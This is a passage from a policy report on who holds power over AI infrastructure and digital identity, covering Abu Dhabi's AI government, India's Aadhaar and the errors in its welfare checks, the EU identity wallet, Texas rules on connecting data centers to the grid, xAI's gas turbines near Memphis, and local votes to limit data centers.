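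Stanciuc argues that all this works only because an absolute monarchy can rebuild the state in a way that no democracy could. Central command surely speeds things up, since one order can make 40 public bodies share their data. But Estonia, a democracy, has linked its public databases for more than two decades, and for many of their records, Estonians can look up which agencies have viewed them. Abu Dhabi could let residents do the same without slowing its services. Officials recognize that they need public trust. Rashid (2026), in *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services*, names trust and privacy as the main challenge, and Wesam Lootah, who directs the digital program, discussed guardrails with Yovchev (2026), in *TAMM & AI in Government*.

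### American chips, and whom they constrain

Abu Dhabi doesn't make advanced AI chips, and Nvidia needs a US export license to sell them there. In return for access, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centers. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report on how a former CIA operative went from investigating G42's links to China to helping Abu Dhabi meet US security demands. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to G42.

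The US government could refuse the next license. It could also order Microsoft to stop updating the sovereign cloud, as it could with Bleu. Either would seriously harm a country that wants to sell computing to the world.

It would do much less to weaken the government's power over residents, because running an emirate takes little computing. The official portal u.ae's *AI enabled digital transformation via PPPP* puts the sovereign cloud's capacity at more than 11 million interactions a day, or about 127 a second. If each interaction kept an advanced chip busy for 10 seconds, which is a generous assumption, the cloud would need about 1,270 chips on average. At 2 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 2.5 megawatts, a little over 1% of what the campus's first two buildings can supply. Peak demand would require several times more, but Abu Dhabi could still meet it with chips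 it already has and with Falcon or another open model.

The known terms of the chip deal concern China and investment, and none protects residents from their own government. American suppliers could enforce such protections themselves, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200, but Microsoft's action depended on the kind of reporting that Abu Dhabi makes dangerous. In 2019 The New York Times reported that US officials believed the UAE was using ToTok, a popular messaging app, to spy on its users. The Associated Press found that G42 was the app's only registered shareholder. ToTok's makers denied the charge.

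The American partnerships may even give the US government access to people's data, since the CLOUD Act also covers data that Microsoft controls in Abu Dhabi. The outside limits do constrain Abu Dhabi, but mostly in what it can do abroad, so the café owner gains very little from them.

### China controls more companies and owns fewer

China's government owns the power grid, the telephone networks and the biggest banks, but private companies built most of its leading AI models. Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot compete hard with one another, and customers can switch between them. The Communist Party keeps control through party committees in large companies, small special state stakes in units of Alibaba and ByteDance, and a requirement that companies register public chatbots with the internet regulator. In November 2020 regulators halted the payment company Ant's public share offering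 two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized them. The party could organize a joint threat, in Clayton and colleagues' sense, without owning the suppliers.

The national online identity scheme, which took effect on July 15, 2025, could make this easier. People give a government system their identity details and a face scan, and receive a code that lets them sign in to websites without revealing their names. This gives them more privacy from companies, but the government's system can learn where they sign in. The scheme is officially voluntary. Lao Dongyan, a law professor in Beijing, warned before its launch that it could let the authorities watch everything a person does online. If websites began to require the code, the authorities could shut someone out of all of them by withdrawing it, and having many competing companies to choose from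 would no longer help.

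## Aadhaar: one identity system for welfare, banking and phones

India's Aadhaar is the largest biometric identity system in the world. About 1.34 billion people hold an Aadhaar number, according to the Ministry of Electronics and IT's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication* (2026). Like UAE Pass in Abu Dhabi, it gives access to public services and to private ones such as bank accounts. Indian courts, journalists and economists have examined Aadhaar for more than a decade, so there is much better evidence of what happens when it fails than there is for UAE Pass.

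### How a check works

To enroll, people visit a center and give their name, date of birth, gender and address. Staff photograph their faces and scan their irises and all ten fingers. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), the government agency that runs Aadhaar, compares these scans with everyone else's to make sure nobody enrolls twice. It then issues a random 12-digit number. Foreigners who live in India can get one too, so the number doesn't prove citizenship.

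To check who someone is, a bank or ration shop sends the person's Aadhaar number and a new scan of a finger, iris or face to UIDAI's central database. The database compares the scan only with the record under that number and returns a yes or no. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) points out that nobody can send a fingerprint alone and ask whose it is. People can also prove who they are with a one-time code that UIDAI sends to their registered phone. In a fuller check, which banks use for new customers, UIDAI also returns the person's name, address and photograph.

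UIDAI can change any record in the database, and it decides which organizations may send requests. It records who sent each request and when, but not the purpose of the check. The Aadhaar Act lets the government obtain these records on national security grounds.

By September 2026 UIDAI was handling about 100 million identity checks a day for more than 600 organizations and preparing for up to 300 million, according to IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026). AI-based face checks are growing much faster than the rest. The Ministry of Electronics and IT's *UIDAI records 231 crore Aadhaar authentication transactions in November* (2025) reports 283 million face checks in November 2025, up from 120 million a year earlier, while total checks grew by 8.5%. Face checks made up about 12% of that month's total.

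In a face check, an AI model turns the new photograph into a list of numbers and measures how close they are to the numbers for the enrolled face. Other software checks for signs of a printed picture or a mask. The check needs only an ordinary phone, which helps people whose fingerprints have worn away. Somebody has to choose how close a match must be, and a stricter setting stops more impostors but also rejects more legitimate users.

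### How one failed check spreads

Aadhaar matters so much because other databases contain its numbers. A parliamentary committee found that by July 2026 officials had linked 99.8% of the country's ration cards to Aadhaar (PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*). The government can also send a welfare payment to an Aadhaar number, and the banking system forwards it to the account the person linked most recently. Many people have used Aadhaar to get a SIM card, and may then receive their one-time codes on that phone number.

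A farm laborer whose fingerprints have worn down may fail the scan at the ration shop, and fail again when she tries to withdraw her wages from a village banking agent who uses the same kind of reader. She could use a one-time code, but only if UIDAI has her current phone number. She can update the number in UIDAI's app if she owns a smartphone. Otherwise she has to travel to a center to update it.

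Many more people could be left without a working method if the same people tend to have trouble with both. Suppose, with invented rates, that fingerprints fail for 5% of people and codes for 10%. If the two failures are unrelated, both methods fail for 0.5% of people, or 4 million of India's roughly 800 million ration beneficiaries. If half of those with bad fingerprints also lack a working registered phone, both methods fail for 2.5%, or 20 million.

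Under the Aadhaar Act, nobody may lose a benefit because an identity check fails, and officials must accept other identification when one does. But the person behind the counter has to apply that rule. Satish Dhebe, who owns a ration shop near Pune, told Outlook India for its article *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years* that shops can't distribute grain without an electronic identity check, which requires Aadhaar and a linked mobile number.

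The parliamentary committee found that biometric checks still fail for some elderly people and manual laborers. It also counted 29.1 million "suspect" beneficiaries, mostly holders of inactive ration cards. Some of those cards must belong to people who have died or moved away, but a card also goes unused when its holder can't pass the check. The program could still have added 7.9 million people before reaching its legal ceiling.

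### The Jharkhand experiment

The best evidence comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, where the government let economists randomize which subdistricts introduced Aadhaar checks at ration shops first. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) covers 132 subdistricts with about 15 million beneficiaries. In 87 of them, a household member had to pass a check on a handheld device before the dealer could sell the household its subsidized grain. The other 45 initially kept the old system, which relied mostly on paper records.

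The researchers surveyed nearly 4,000 households and compared the grain those households received with what the state had sent to their shops. The difference is leakage, mostly grain that dealers sell illegally on the open market. Leakage was about 20% of the grain's value under the old system.

The checks alone did not measurably reduce it. They raised the average household's cost of collecting rations by about 17%, partly because more trips to the shop ended without grain. The average household received about as much as before, but the value of benefits fell by about 10% for the roughly one quarter of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card when the study began.

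Leakage probably stayed the same because a fingerprint scan shows only that a customer came to the shop. The scan makes it hard for a dealer to invent customers, but it doesn't detect a dealer who gives a real customer 20 kilograms and records 25.

In July 2017 the state began to use the devices' records to cut the grain it sent to dealers. If a dealer received 10,000 kilograms a month and his device recorded sales of 9,000, the records would show 10,000 kilograms in storage after ten months, and the state would send him nothing the next month. If he had already sold that grain illegally, there would be none for his customers. An honest dealer's customers would also go without if his device had failed to record some sales because of a bad connection.

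Leakage fell sharply during these deductions. But between a fifth and a third of the cut in shipments was grain that beneficiaries would otherwise have received. The state suspended the deductions within months, after dealers and beneficiaries objected. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

The paper attributes the harm mainly to how the state managed the change. This is somewhat encouraging, because Jharkhand could have managed it differently, for example by writing off the old discrepancies and deducting only new ones. But the records let the state reduce thousands of shops' supplies with one formula, and it had no comparable way to find out which customers then went without.

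### Samagra Vedika and the wrong Syed Ali

Aadhaar can confirm a person's identity, but not whether they are poor enough for subsidized food. In 2016 the southern state of Telangana began using a system called Samagra Vedika to check this. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024) describes how the system searches up to 30 government databases and combines the results into a profile of each person. Because names and addresses vary between databases, it uses machine learning to match entries that appear to belong to the same person. If a profile shows that someone breaks an eligibility rule, such as the ban on owning a car, the system marks the family as ineligible. An official can overrule it but must give reasons and evidence.

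Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad, lost her family's ration card in 2016. Five years later, officials rejected her application for a new one because the system had matched her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. With a nonprofit's help, she traced the car's real owner. Officials then accepted that the match was wrong but refused her again, saying her family's income was too high. Journalists found this was untrue.

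If every database had contained Aadhaar numbers, the system would probably not have confused the two men, but compiling a profile of anyone in the state would also have been easier.

Telangana canceled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019 without notice. In April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck cards canceled based on a computer algorithm, according to The News Minute's *Should be cautious SC pulls Telangana over 19 lakh cancelled ration cards*. About 492,000 households applied. By July, officials had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. The state had said it linked a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases.

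The 7.5% only approximates the algorithm's error rate. Families who knew they had been wronged were more likely to apply, which would push the number up. But some wronged families had moved or never heard of the review, and the officials who decided the applications had often sided with the algorithm before, which would push it down. Some cards may also have been canceled for reasons unrelated to Samagra Vedika.

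Even a very accurate system can be wrong about many of the families it rejects. Suppose 50,000 of a million families own a car, and the system correctly rejects all of them but also wrongly rejects 2% of the other 950,000. The state could truthfully report an error rate of 2%, although 19,000 of the 69,000 rejected families, more than a quarter, have no car.

Jayesh Ranjan, a senior state official, defended Samagra Vedika by saying that in-person verification had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. That was a real problem, but outsiders can't easily judge whether the new system is better. The state refused a request for the source code, saying that Posidex, which built the system, had rights over it. Telangana was still using the technology to issue new ration cards in January 2024, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024).

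### What Aadhaar has made easier

Millions of Indians once had no document that a bank in another state would accept, and Aadhaar gave them one. UIDAI's chairman, Neelkanth Mishra, says it allows "trust to be established at a distance and at a very low cost." A bank can check a new customer in minutes without copying papers or sending anyone to the customer's home. World Bank surveys found that the share of adults with an account rose from 35% in 2011 to about 80% in 2017. Much of that rise came from a large government campaign to open accounts, which Aadhaar made easier to carry out.

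Aadhaar gave fewer people their first identity document than its supporters sometimes suggest. Someone without papers could enrol if an approved "introducer" vouched for them, but in 2015 UIDAI disclosed that about 219,000 of the first 835 million holders, or 0.03%, had enrolled that way. For most people, the benefit was having one identity that worked everywhere. A construction worker from Bihar can now collect rations at a shop in Mumbai, which was rarely possible when each ration card was valid at only one village shop.

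Biometric payments can also reduce theft without excluding many people. Before the Jharkhand study, the same three economists tested biometric smartcards for paying pensions and public-works wages in a part of Andhra Pradesh with about 19 million people. Payments arrived sooner, and leakage in the works program fell by about 40%. The researchers found no sign that fewer people got access. The cards were separate from Aadhaar, and officials could still pay people who didn't have one, which probably explains much of the difference from Jharkhand.

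Savings from preventing fraud are harder to measure. Officials across India removed 68 million ration cards between 2013 and 2025. Removing a duplicate card saves public money, but so does removing a poor family's only card. A total that doesn't separate the two kinds of removal can't show how much fraud Aadhaar prevented.

### The Supreme Court's ban on private use

The Aadhaar Act of 2016 allowed private companies to use Aadhaar checks under any law or contract. The government also ordered people to link their Aadhaar numbers to their bank accounts and mobile phones. In September 2018, the Supreme Court ruled four to one in *Puttaswamy v. Union of India* that the government could require Aadhaar for welfare benefits and income tax. But it struck down the orders on bank accounts and phones, along with the part of Section 57 of the Act that opened the system to companies.

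The majority asked whether each use had a legitimate aim and whether the intrusion on privacy was proportionate. It accepted that the state needs to know who receives its money. The order on bank accounts failed the test because it treated every customer as a possible money launderer. The majority also feared that companies would exploit people's biometric and demographic information commercially. After the ruling on Section 57, companies could no longer use the system just by showing that it was cheap or convenient.

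Justice D. Y. Chandrachud dissented and would have struck down the whole act. The government had passed it as a "money bill," which the upper house of parliament can't block, and he called this a fraud on the constitution. He also warned that linked databases could be used to profile individuals, and that people's rights shouldn't depend on whether a machine recognizes them.

The strict ban lasted only about five months. In March 2019 the government issued an emergency order, which Parliament replaced with a law that July. The law deleted Section 57 but lets banks and phone companies use Aadhaar checks if the customer agrees. They must accept other documents too. The law also allows other uses that the government may prescribe in the interest of the state.

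The government opened Aadhaar much further through rules dated January 31, 2025, without needing a new vote in Parliament. Under these rules, a private company can propose a use to the relevant ministry and, if the central government approves, check people's identities through Aadhaar, according to Mondaq's *Aadhaar Authentication for Private Entities*. The Ministry of Electronics and IT (2025) named online shopping, travel, hotels and health care as possible uses. In September 2026, UIDAI released software that lets banks and other companies build face checks into their apps (IANS's *UIDAI launches Aadhaar Face Authentication SDK and Sandbox* (2026)).

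Lawyers can defend the new rules on the grounds that they rest on a statute and require consent, whereas the 2018 ruling objected partly to compulsion and to private contracts as a basis for using Aadhaar. But the judges also objected to commercial use itself, and the 2025 rules allow a good deal of it, so the government has bypassed the court's hard limit without getting it overturned.

Consent also means less when a customer has little choice. If a phone shop can activate a SIM card in two minutes with Aadhaar but takes three days with a passport, most customers will agree to use Aadhaar. Starlink is one of the companies that can use the system, and UIDAI (2026) lists it as having joined in August 2025.

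### Europe's identity wallet

The European Union is introducing a digital identity that should reveal much less about where people use it. Under a regulation that took effect in May 2024, every member state must offer its residents at least one identity wallet, a phone app that stores official credentials. The deadline is late December 2026, so there is still little evidence of how well the protections work. Germany had planned to launch its wallet in January 2027, just after the deadline. Banks and some other companies have until late 2027 to start accepting the wallets.

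When a government issues a credential, it adds a digital signature that anyone can verify. A customer buying wine online, for example, can use an app to show the shop that they are over 18 without revealing their name or date of birth. The shop's computer verifies the signature itself, so the government doesn't learn about the purchase. With an ordinary Aadhaar check, the shop would have to query the central database. Aadhaar does have an offline option, a signed QR code, but 100 million checks a day go through the database.

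The regulation adds legal protections to this design. Wallet providers may not collect information about how people use the app unless they need it to run the service. Wallet providers and credential issuers may not track or link a user's transactions without the user's permission. Companies must register and declare what information they intend to ask for, which makes it easier to catch those that ask for more than they need.

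The technology doesn't fully enforce these rules. In 2024, cryptographers warned that signatures in the planned design could work like serial numbers. If the wine shop and the government compared their records, they could match a signature to a person, even though the app had shown only an age. Issuing a batch of single-use credentials stops two shops from matching their customers, but the issuer can still recognize each credential. The cryptographers recommended anonymous credentials instead, which let the app prove it holds a valid signature without showing it.

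A wallet also does little for someone whose phone has broken or whose credential the government has revoked. It weakens what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, the ability to watch users, but leaves most of the chokepoint effect, the ability to shut them out.

### Keeping a way in without a phone

The regulation deals with part of that problem by making the wallet voluntary. People must still be able to access public and private services by other existing means, and nobody may disadvantage them for not using a wallet.

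India's petroleum ministry announced that, from October 1, 2026, households would have to complete a biometric Aadhaar check to keep buying cooking gas at the subsidized price. IANS's *Aadhaar authentication mandatory for subsidised LPG refills from Oct 1* (2026) reports that about 274 million customers, almost 90%, had done so by September 19. The others can still buy gas, but they lose a subsidy of about 210 rupees (a little over $2) on a standard cylinder. Customers who formally opt out get smaller cylinders, if any are available nearby. The European regulation would probably forbid a government from charging people more in this way for not using its wallet.

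The European protection also has a gap, because the "other existing means" could be another website. France's highest administrative court went further in 2022, ruling that the government could not require foreigners to apply for residence permits online unless it kept another route for people who couldn't complete the online procedure even with help. In 2023, 94% of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved a constitutional right to digital integrity, which includes a right to an offline life.

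A staffed office is expensive, and the cost per visitor rises as more people go online. If an office costs $500,000 a year, each visit costs $10 when there are 50,000 visits and $100 when there are 5,000. A government that wants to save money will therefore be tempted to close the office when the remaining visitors are those who most need it. The clerks also need the authority to override the computer. An office can easily help someone with worn fingerprints or no phone, but Bismillah Bee reached officials in person and they still left her without a card.

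## Texas and Memphis: who gets electricity first

AI companies depend on electricity suppliers much as customers depend on AI companies. To connect a new data center to the grid, a company usually needs approval from a utility, a grid operator and a state regulator, so public bodies can block or delay even the richest companies. A 2025 Texas law lets utilities cut off new data centers during a power shortage, and in August 2026 the state's governor stopped large new ones from connecting. Around Memphis, xAI (now part of SpaceX) avoided much of the wait for a grid connection by running its own gas turbines.

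### How a data center gets power

A large load is a single electricity customer big enough to need special grid rules, such as a data center that draws hundreds of megawatts. Its developer asks the local utility for a connection and joins a queue. Engineers study whether the existing lines and substations can carry the extra power on the hottest afternoon of the year, or with a major line out of service. Often the existing equipment can't, so the utility has to build upgrades, which can take years. The developer puts down a deposit, and when everything is ready the data center gets final approval to switch on.

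In much of the country, customers pay not only for electricity but also for capacity, which is a power plant's promise to be available when demand is highest. Texas has no capacity market and relies on high prices during shortages to attract new plants.

A developer that doesn't want to wait can generate power on site. It may then need little more than a gas supply and an air pollution permit.

| Decision | Who usually makes it |
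|---|---|
| Which requests are real, and which to study first | Utility and grid operator |
| Who pays for new lines and substations | State and federal regulators |
| How much capacity to buy for future demand | Grid operator, under federal rules |
| Whether gas turbines may run on site | State or local air agency |
| Who loses power first in a shortage | Grid operator and utilities |

It is hard to tell which requests are real. In June 2026, ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, was tracking more than 438 gigawatts of large-load requests, nearly 90% of them from data centers, according to Utility Dive. By September the queue had grown to 474 gigawatts. As of 2025, ERCOT's customers had never used more than about 85.5 gigawatts at once.

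Most of these projects will never be built. A company that wants one 500-megawatt site can apply in four places and take whichever connection comes first, which adds 2,000 megawatts to the queue. Other customers may end up paying for lines that nobody uses if planners believe all four requests, but a real project could wait for years if they are too skeptical.

### What SB 6 requires

Texas tried to sort out the queue with the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which took effect in June 2025. The law sets connection standards for sites that would draw more than 75 megawatts, a threshold the state's Public Utility Commission can lower. A developer must show a right to use the land, pay at least $100,000 for the first study and make a financial commitment toward new transmission lines.

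The developer must also tell the utility whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change or drop this one. This should expose some duplicate requests, but not those made in other states, such as Ohio. The utility may share the answer only with the commission and ERCOT, so the public can't see it.

SB 6 also lets ERCOT, when it expects an emergency, pay large loads that have volunteered to use less power, with at least 24 hours' notice. If the shortage gets worse and ERCOT has used nearly all its other market tools, it can have utilities order data centers with large backup generators to either run the generators or cut demand. Air pollution limits still apply, so some sites may only be able to cut demand.

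In the last step, utilities have to start cutting customers off. They must be able to include high-voltage customers that connect after 2025, and any equipment needed to shut those customers off must be in place before they connect. Certain critical industrial and natural gas sites are exempt. The law sets no minimum size for this rule, although Utility Dive describes it as applying to customers of 75 megawatts or more.

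Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that SB 6 could prevent a repeat of February 2021, when millions of households lost power in a winter storm while nearby industrial sites kept running. If a Texas home uses 4 kilowatts in a cold snap, turning off one 600-megawatt data center would free enough power for 150,000 homes. But SB 6's shutoff rule doesn't cover data centers that connected before 2026.

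Like SpaceX with Starshield, ERCOT can cut off particular users while the network keeps running for others. But Texas legislators voted publicly to give ERCOT this power and wrote down when it may be used. Developers can read those conditions before spending any money, whereas Ukrainian crews learned of their speed limit when their drones lost contact.

Later rules give ERCOT more discretion. When grid voltage dips for a fraction of a second, data centers may switch to their own backup supply to protect their equipment. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data centers in northern Virginia left the grid at almost the same moment, and operators had to cut generation quickly to keep the system stable. Texas now requires large loads to stay connected through such dips. If ERCOT judges that a site poses an imminent risk, it can order the site off the grid and keep it off until the owner convinces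 ERCOT that the site complies, according to an engineering firm quoted by Utility Dive.

Industry groups have objected to the cost of complying. One representative told E&E News that her members would pay $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt (*Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). Data center companies also argue that ERCOT has no power to regulate retail customers, and they may take that argument to court.

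### The halt in Texas

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a "comprehensive verification and audit" of data centers in the connection process before any more could move forward (letter quoted in Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT*, 2026). ERCOT had been about to announce how it had sorted the projects in Batch Zero, its first study of many large loads together, but postponed the announcement the same day.

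ERCOT also stopped giving final approval to data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. This meant that 17 projects that had completed every other step would have to wait. Together, they would eventually demand 6,608 megawatts (ERCOT, 2026).

Smaller sites could keep connecting. In April, ERCOT had counted 157 data center and cryptocurrency projects between 25 and 75 megawatts, totaling about 8,766 megawatts. That was more than the combined megawatts of the 17 projects that Abbott's order held back.

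The audit mostly tests whether a project is ready to build. ERCOT planned to check things like land rights, construction contracts and financial security, and to inspect some sites. Projects that fail or don't answer lose their place in Batch Zero. ERCOT is also collecting information for a separate report on how data centers affect communities, but it has not said that harming a community would disqualify a project. Cobler reported in *Data center audit lacks specifics* (2026) that policy watchers doubted the audits would do much to curb growth.

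The timing was convenient for Abbott, who was running for re-election. ERCOT would approve no large data centers until after the November midterms (Inside Climate News, *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*). In September, while the halt was in force, the commission adopted weaker connection standards than it had proposed in March, dropping a non-refundable fee and giving developers more time to meet their deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

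In September, ERCOT told utilities which of their customers' projects it had provisionally included, subject to conditions such as passing the audit. Its timetable called for a report on December 10 and a commission meeting on December 17. On that schedule, the halt was still in force in early December 2026. Projects that need further study will wait much longer. ERCOT's deadline for the Batch Zero results is April 2027, and it warned that the audit could affect that date.

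One letter from the governor stopped 17 nearly finished projects. This is much quicker than suing a company or passing a law, but the legislature didn't vote on the halt. Abbott appoints the utility commissioners, so a governor who wanted to favor or punish a particular developer would have some means of doing so. SB 6 limits the emergency shutoff to real shortages, and similar limits on a halt would be sensible.

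### Gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI built its first Colossus data center in an old Memphis factory in 2024 and had it running within about four months. The local grid couldn't supply it that quickly. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal company that generates most of the region's electricity, had to approve any request above 100 megawatts, and its board didn't approve 150 megawatts for xAI until that November.

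Meanwhile xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. In spring 2025, aerial photographs taken for the Southern Environmental Law Center showed 35 of them, and xAI didn't have an air permit for any. Mayor Paul Young said only 15 were in use, but thermal images suggested that 33 were running.

xAI and county health officials relied on an exemption for temporary engines that stay in one place for less than a year. Opponents replied that it didn't cover a power plant of this size. In July 2025, the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines, about a year after the first ones had arrived.

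The evidence on air quality is mixed. Memphis paid for tests at three places over two days in June 2025 and reported no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured. The tests left out ozone, which forms partly from turbine exhaust and was already a problem in the county. In August, Time reported that researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville had found from satellite data that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site had risen 79% since before Colossus opened. A peak can rise much more than an average, and satellites don't directly measure air at street level. Without monitors in place before the turbines arrived, it is hard to say how much harm the turbines did.

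For Colossus II, xAI put turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where state regulators also treated them as temporary. The NAACP sued under the Clean Air Act, alleging that xAI had unlawfully installed and run dozens of turbines. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the alleged annual emissions at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The court has not yet tested these figures.

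In June 2026, the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI because the Grok models running at Colossus II support "mission-critical operations" (Morales (2026), in *U.S. gov't asks court to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against Elon Musk's xAI*). xAI told an appeals court that the military relies on Grok for targeting. Judge Debra Brown rejected the government's request in October. On October 30 she also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss, ruling among other things that the turbines aren't "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The case can go ahead, but she has not decided whether xAI broke the law.

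Southaven residents have filed a separate suit over noise from the plant. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'* reports that the companies want the court to dismiss several claims. xAI says its turbines comply with the law, and local officials cite jobs and tax revenue. Memphis has set aside a quarter of xAI's city property taxes for neighborhoods near the site.

Using on-site power changed which public body could refuse xAI. TVA's board can consider whether the region has enough electricity for everyone, but an air agency can consider only pollution. If the agency accepts that the turbines are temporary, xAI needs no outside approval before using them. Neighbors can still sue, as the NAACP did, but by then the turbines are already running. xAI's position in the AI layer also helped it resist control in the electricity layer, because the military's use of Grok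 gave it a powerful ally.

A data center that makes all its own electricity on site doesn't compete with other customers for space on the grid, unless it takes over a plant that already supplies them. For deals of this kind involving existing Texas plants, SB 6 gives ERCOT 120 days to study the proposal, and the commission then has 60 days to approve it, reject it or set conditions. If the commission misses its deadline, the deal goes through. Neighbors and consumer groups can't take part in the proceeding.

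### Who pays for capacity

PJM, the largest US grid operator, serves about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. It buys capacity in auctions that pay every seller in an area the same price. In July 2026, PJM secured 138,318 megawatts for the year that begins in June 2028 (PJM, 2026). The price hit its cap, but PJM's shortfall against the reserve it wanted still grew, according to Howland's *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (2026).

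The cost of the July auction follows from the totals. PJM's last four auctions cost $63.6 billion, and the first three came to about $47.2 billion, which leaves about $16.4 billion. Dividing by 138,318 megawatts and 365 days gives a price of roughly $325 per megawatt per day. One gigawatt of capacity at that price costs:

1,000 megawatts × $325 × 365 days ≈ $119 million a year

The actual bill would differ slightly from $119 million because PJM uses a formula to turn a customer's peak demand into a capacity requirement. A developer can easily afford it. The first gigawatt of Stargate UAE is a $30 billion project, and $119 million is 0.4% of that.

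The effect on other customers may be larger, because new demand raises the price of capacity for everyone. Suppose new data centers raise that price by $50 per megawatt per day, and other customers need 100,000 megawatts. Those customers would then pay about $1.8 billion more a year, even if the data centers pay in full for their own capacity.

Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, attributes $6.3 billion of the July auction's cost, or about 38%, to data centers. Over the four auctions, it attributes nearly half of the total cost to them (Howland (2026), in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). It has made such estimates by comparing an auction's actual cost with what it would have been without data centers. The $6.3 billion therefore includes what data centers themselves pay, so households won't bear all of it. Old plants have also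 closed faster than new ones have connected, which made the extra demand more expensive to meet.

Howland's *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (2026) attributes a much smaller share of total wholesale costs to data centers than their share of capacity costs. Total wholesale costs rose 46% to $56.7 billion in the part of 2026 that the monitor had covered by August.

PJM has to buy capacity for data centers before it knows whether anyone will build them, so a speculative project can raise bills without ever using electricity. In November, the market monitor and state ratepayer advocates urged PJM to delay its December auction until it took data centers out of the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily, Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*.

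### The pledge and the tariffs

In March 2026, seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build, bring or buy the power their data centers need, and to pay for the grid upgrades even if they don't use them. This is roughly what consumer advocates want, but the pledge is voluntary, and a household whose bill goes up has no way to enforce it. It also doesn't bind smaller developers that never signed.

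A tariff is a set of prices and conditions that a regulator approves and a utility must apply. In July 2025, Ohio's regulator approved one for new data centers above 25 megawatts served by the utility AEP Ohio. For up to 12 years, these data centers must pay for at least 85% of the power they said they would need. A developer that reserves 100 megawatts and uses only 40 pays as if it had used 85. Developers must also show that they can afford these payments, and they owe a fee if they leave early.

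AEP Ohio's data center requests fell from about 30 gigawatts to about 13 after the tariff required developers to accept new terms. Some of the dropped requests may have been serious projects that went to another state, but many were probably speculative. Virginia has approved similar minimum payments for large customers of the utility Dominion, starting in 2027.

Tariffs like these protect other customers from paying for unused lines. They do much less to limit the capacity price, which can rise even when every data center pays its own bill. PJM has proposed a separate "backstop" auction to pay for new capacity. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that PJM thinks the plan's success depends on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts.

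### Federal rules on large loads

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale power and interstate transmission, while states regulate sales to the final customer. A data center falls under both. In June 2026, FERC told regional grid operators to fix their rules for large loads, but it didn't go as far as the Trump administration wanted (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). One commissioner said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to fix the rules themselves.

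PJM planned to reduce power to large loads that didn't bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October, saying it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026). Texas had more freedom to act because most of its grid is separate from other states' grids and so largely outside FERC's authority. Its legislature could create the shutoff rule alone, whereas PJM's plan must fit federal law and the laws of 13 states.

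In November, five grid operators sent FERC proposals for connecting large loads to the grid. PJM wants to study new data centers and new power plants together in a one-year review, while other operators focused on flexible demand or on customers that bring their own capacity (Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC still has to decide whether to accept the proposals.

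## Local votes and moratoriums on data centers

Data centers need land, and in much of the United States a city, township or county decides what people may build on it. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers and favored limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where the ballot question was unusual.

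### What the 41 measures asked

Ohio had 21 of the data center measures and Illinois had seven (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). More than half of the 41 measures began as citizens' initiatives (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). In Ohio, the Conserve Ohio campaign helped many communities draft their measures (Whalen, 2026, *Voters across the country reject data centers*).

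| Kind of question | Measures | States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | California, Florida, Ohio | Approved |
| Partial ban, for example on large data centers only | 12 | Kansas, Maine, Ohio | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Ohio | Approved |
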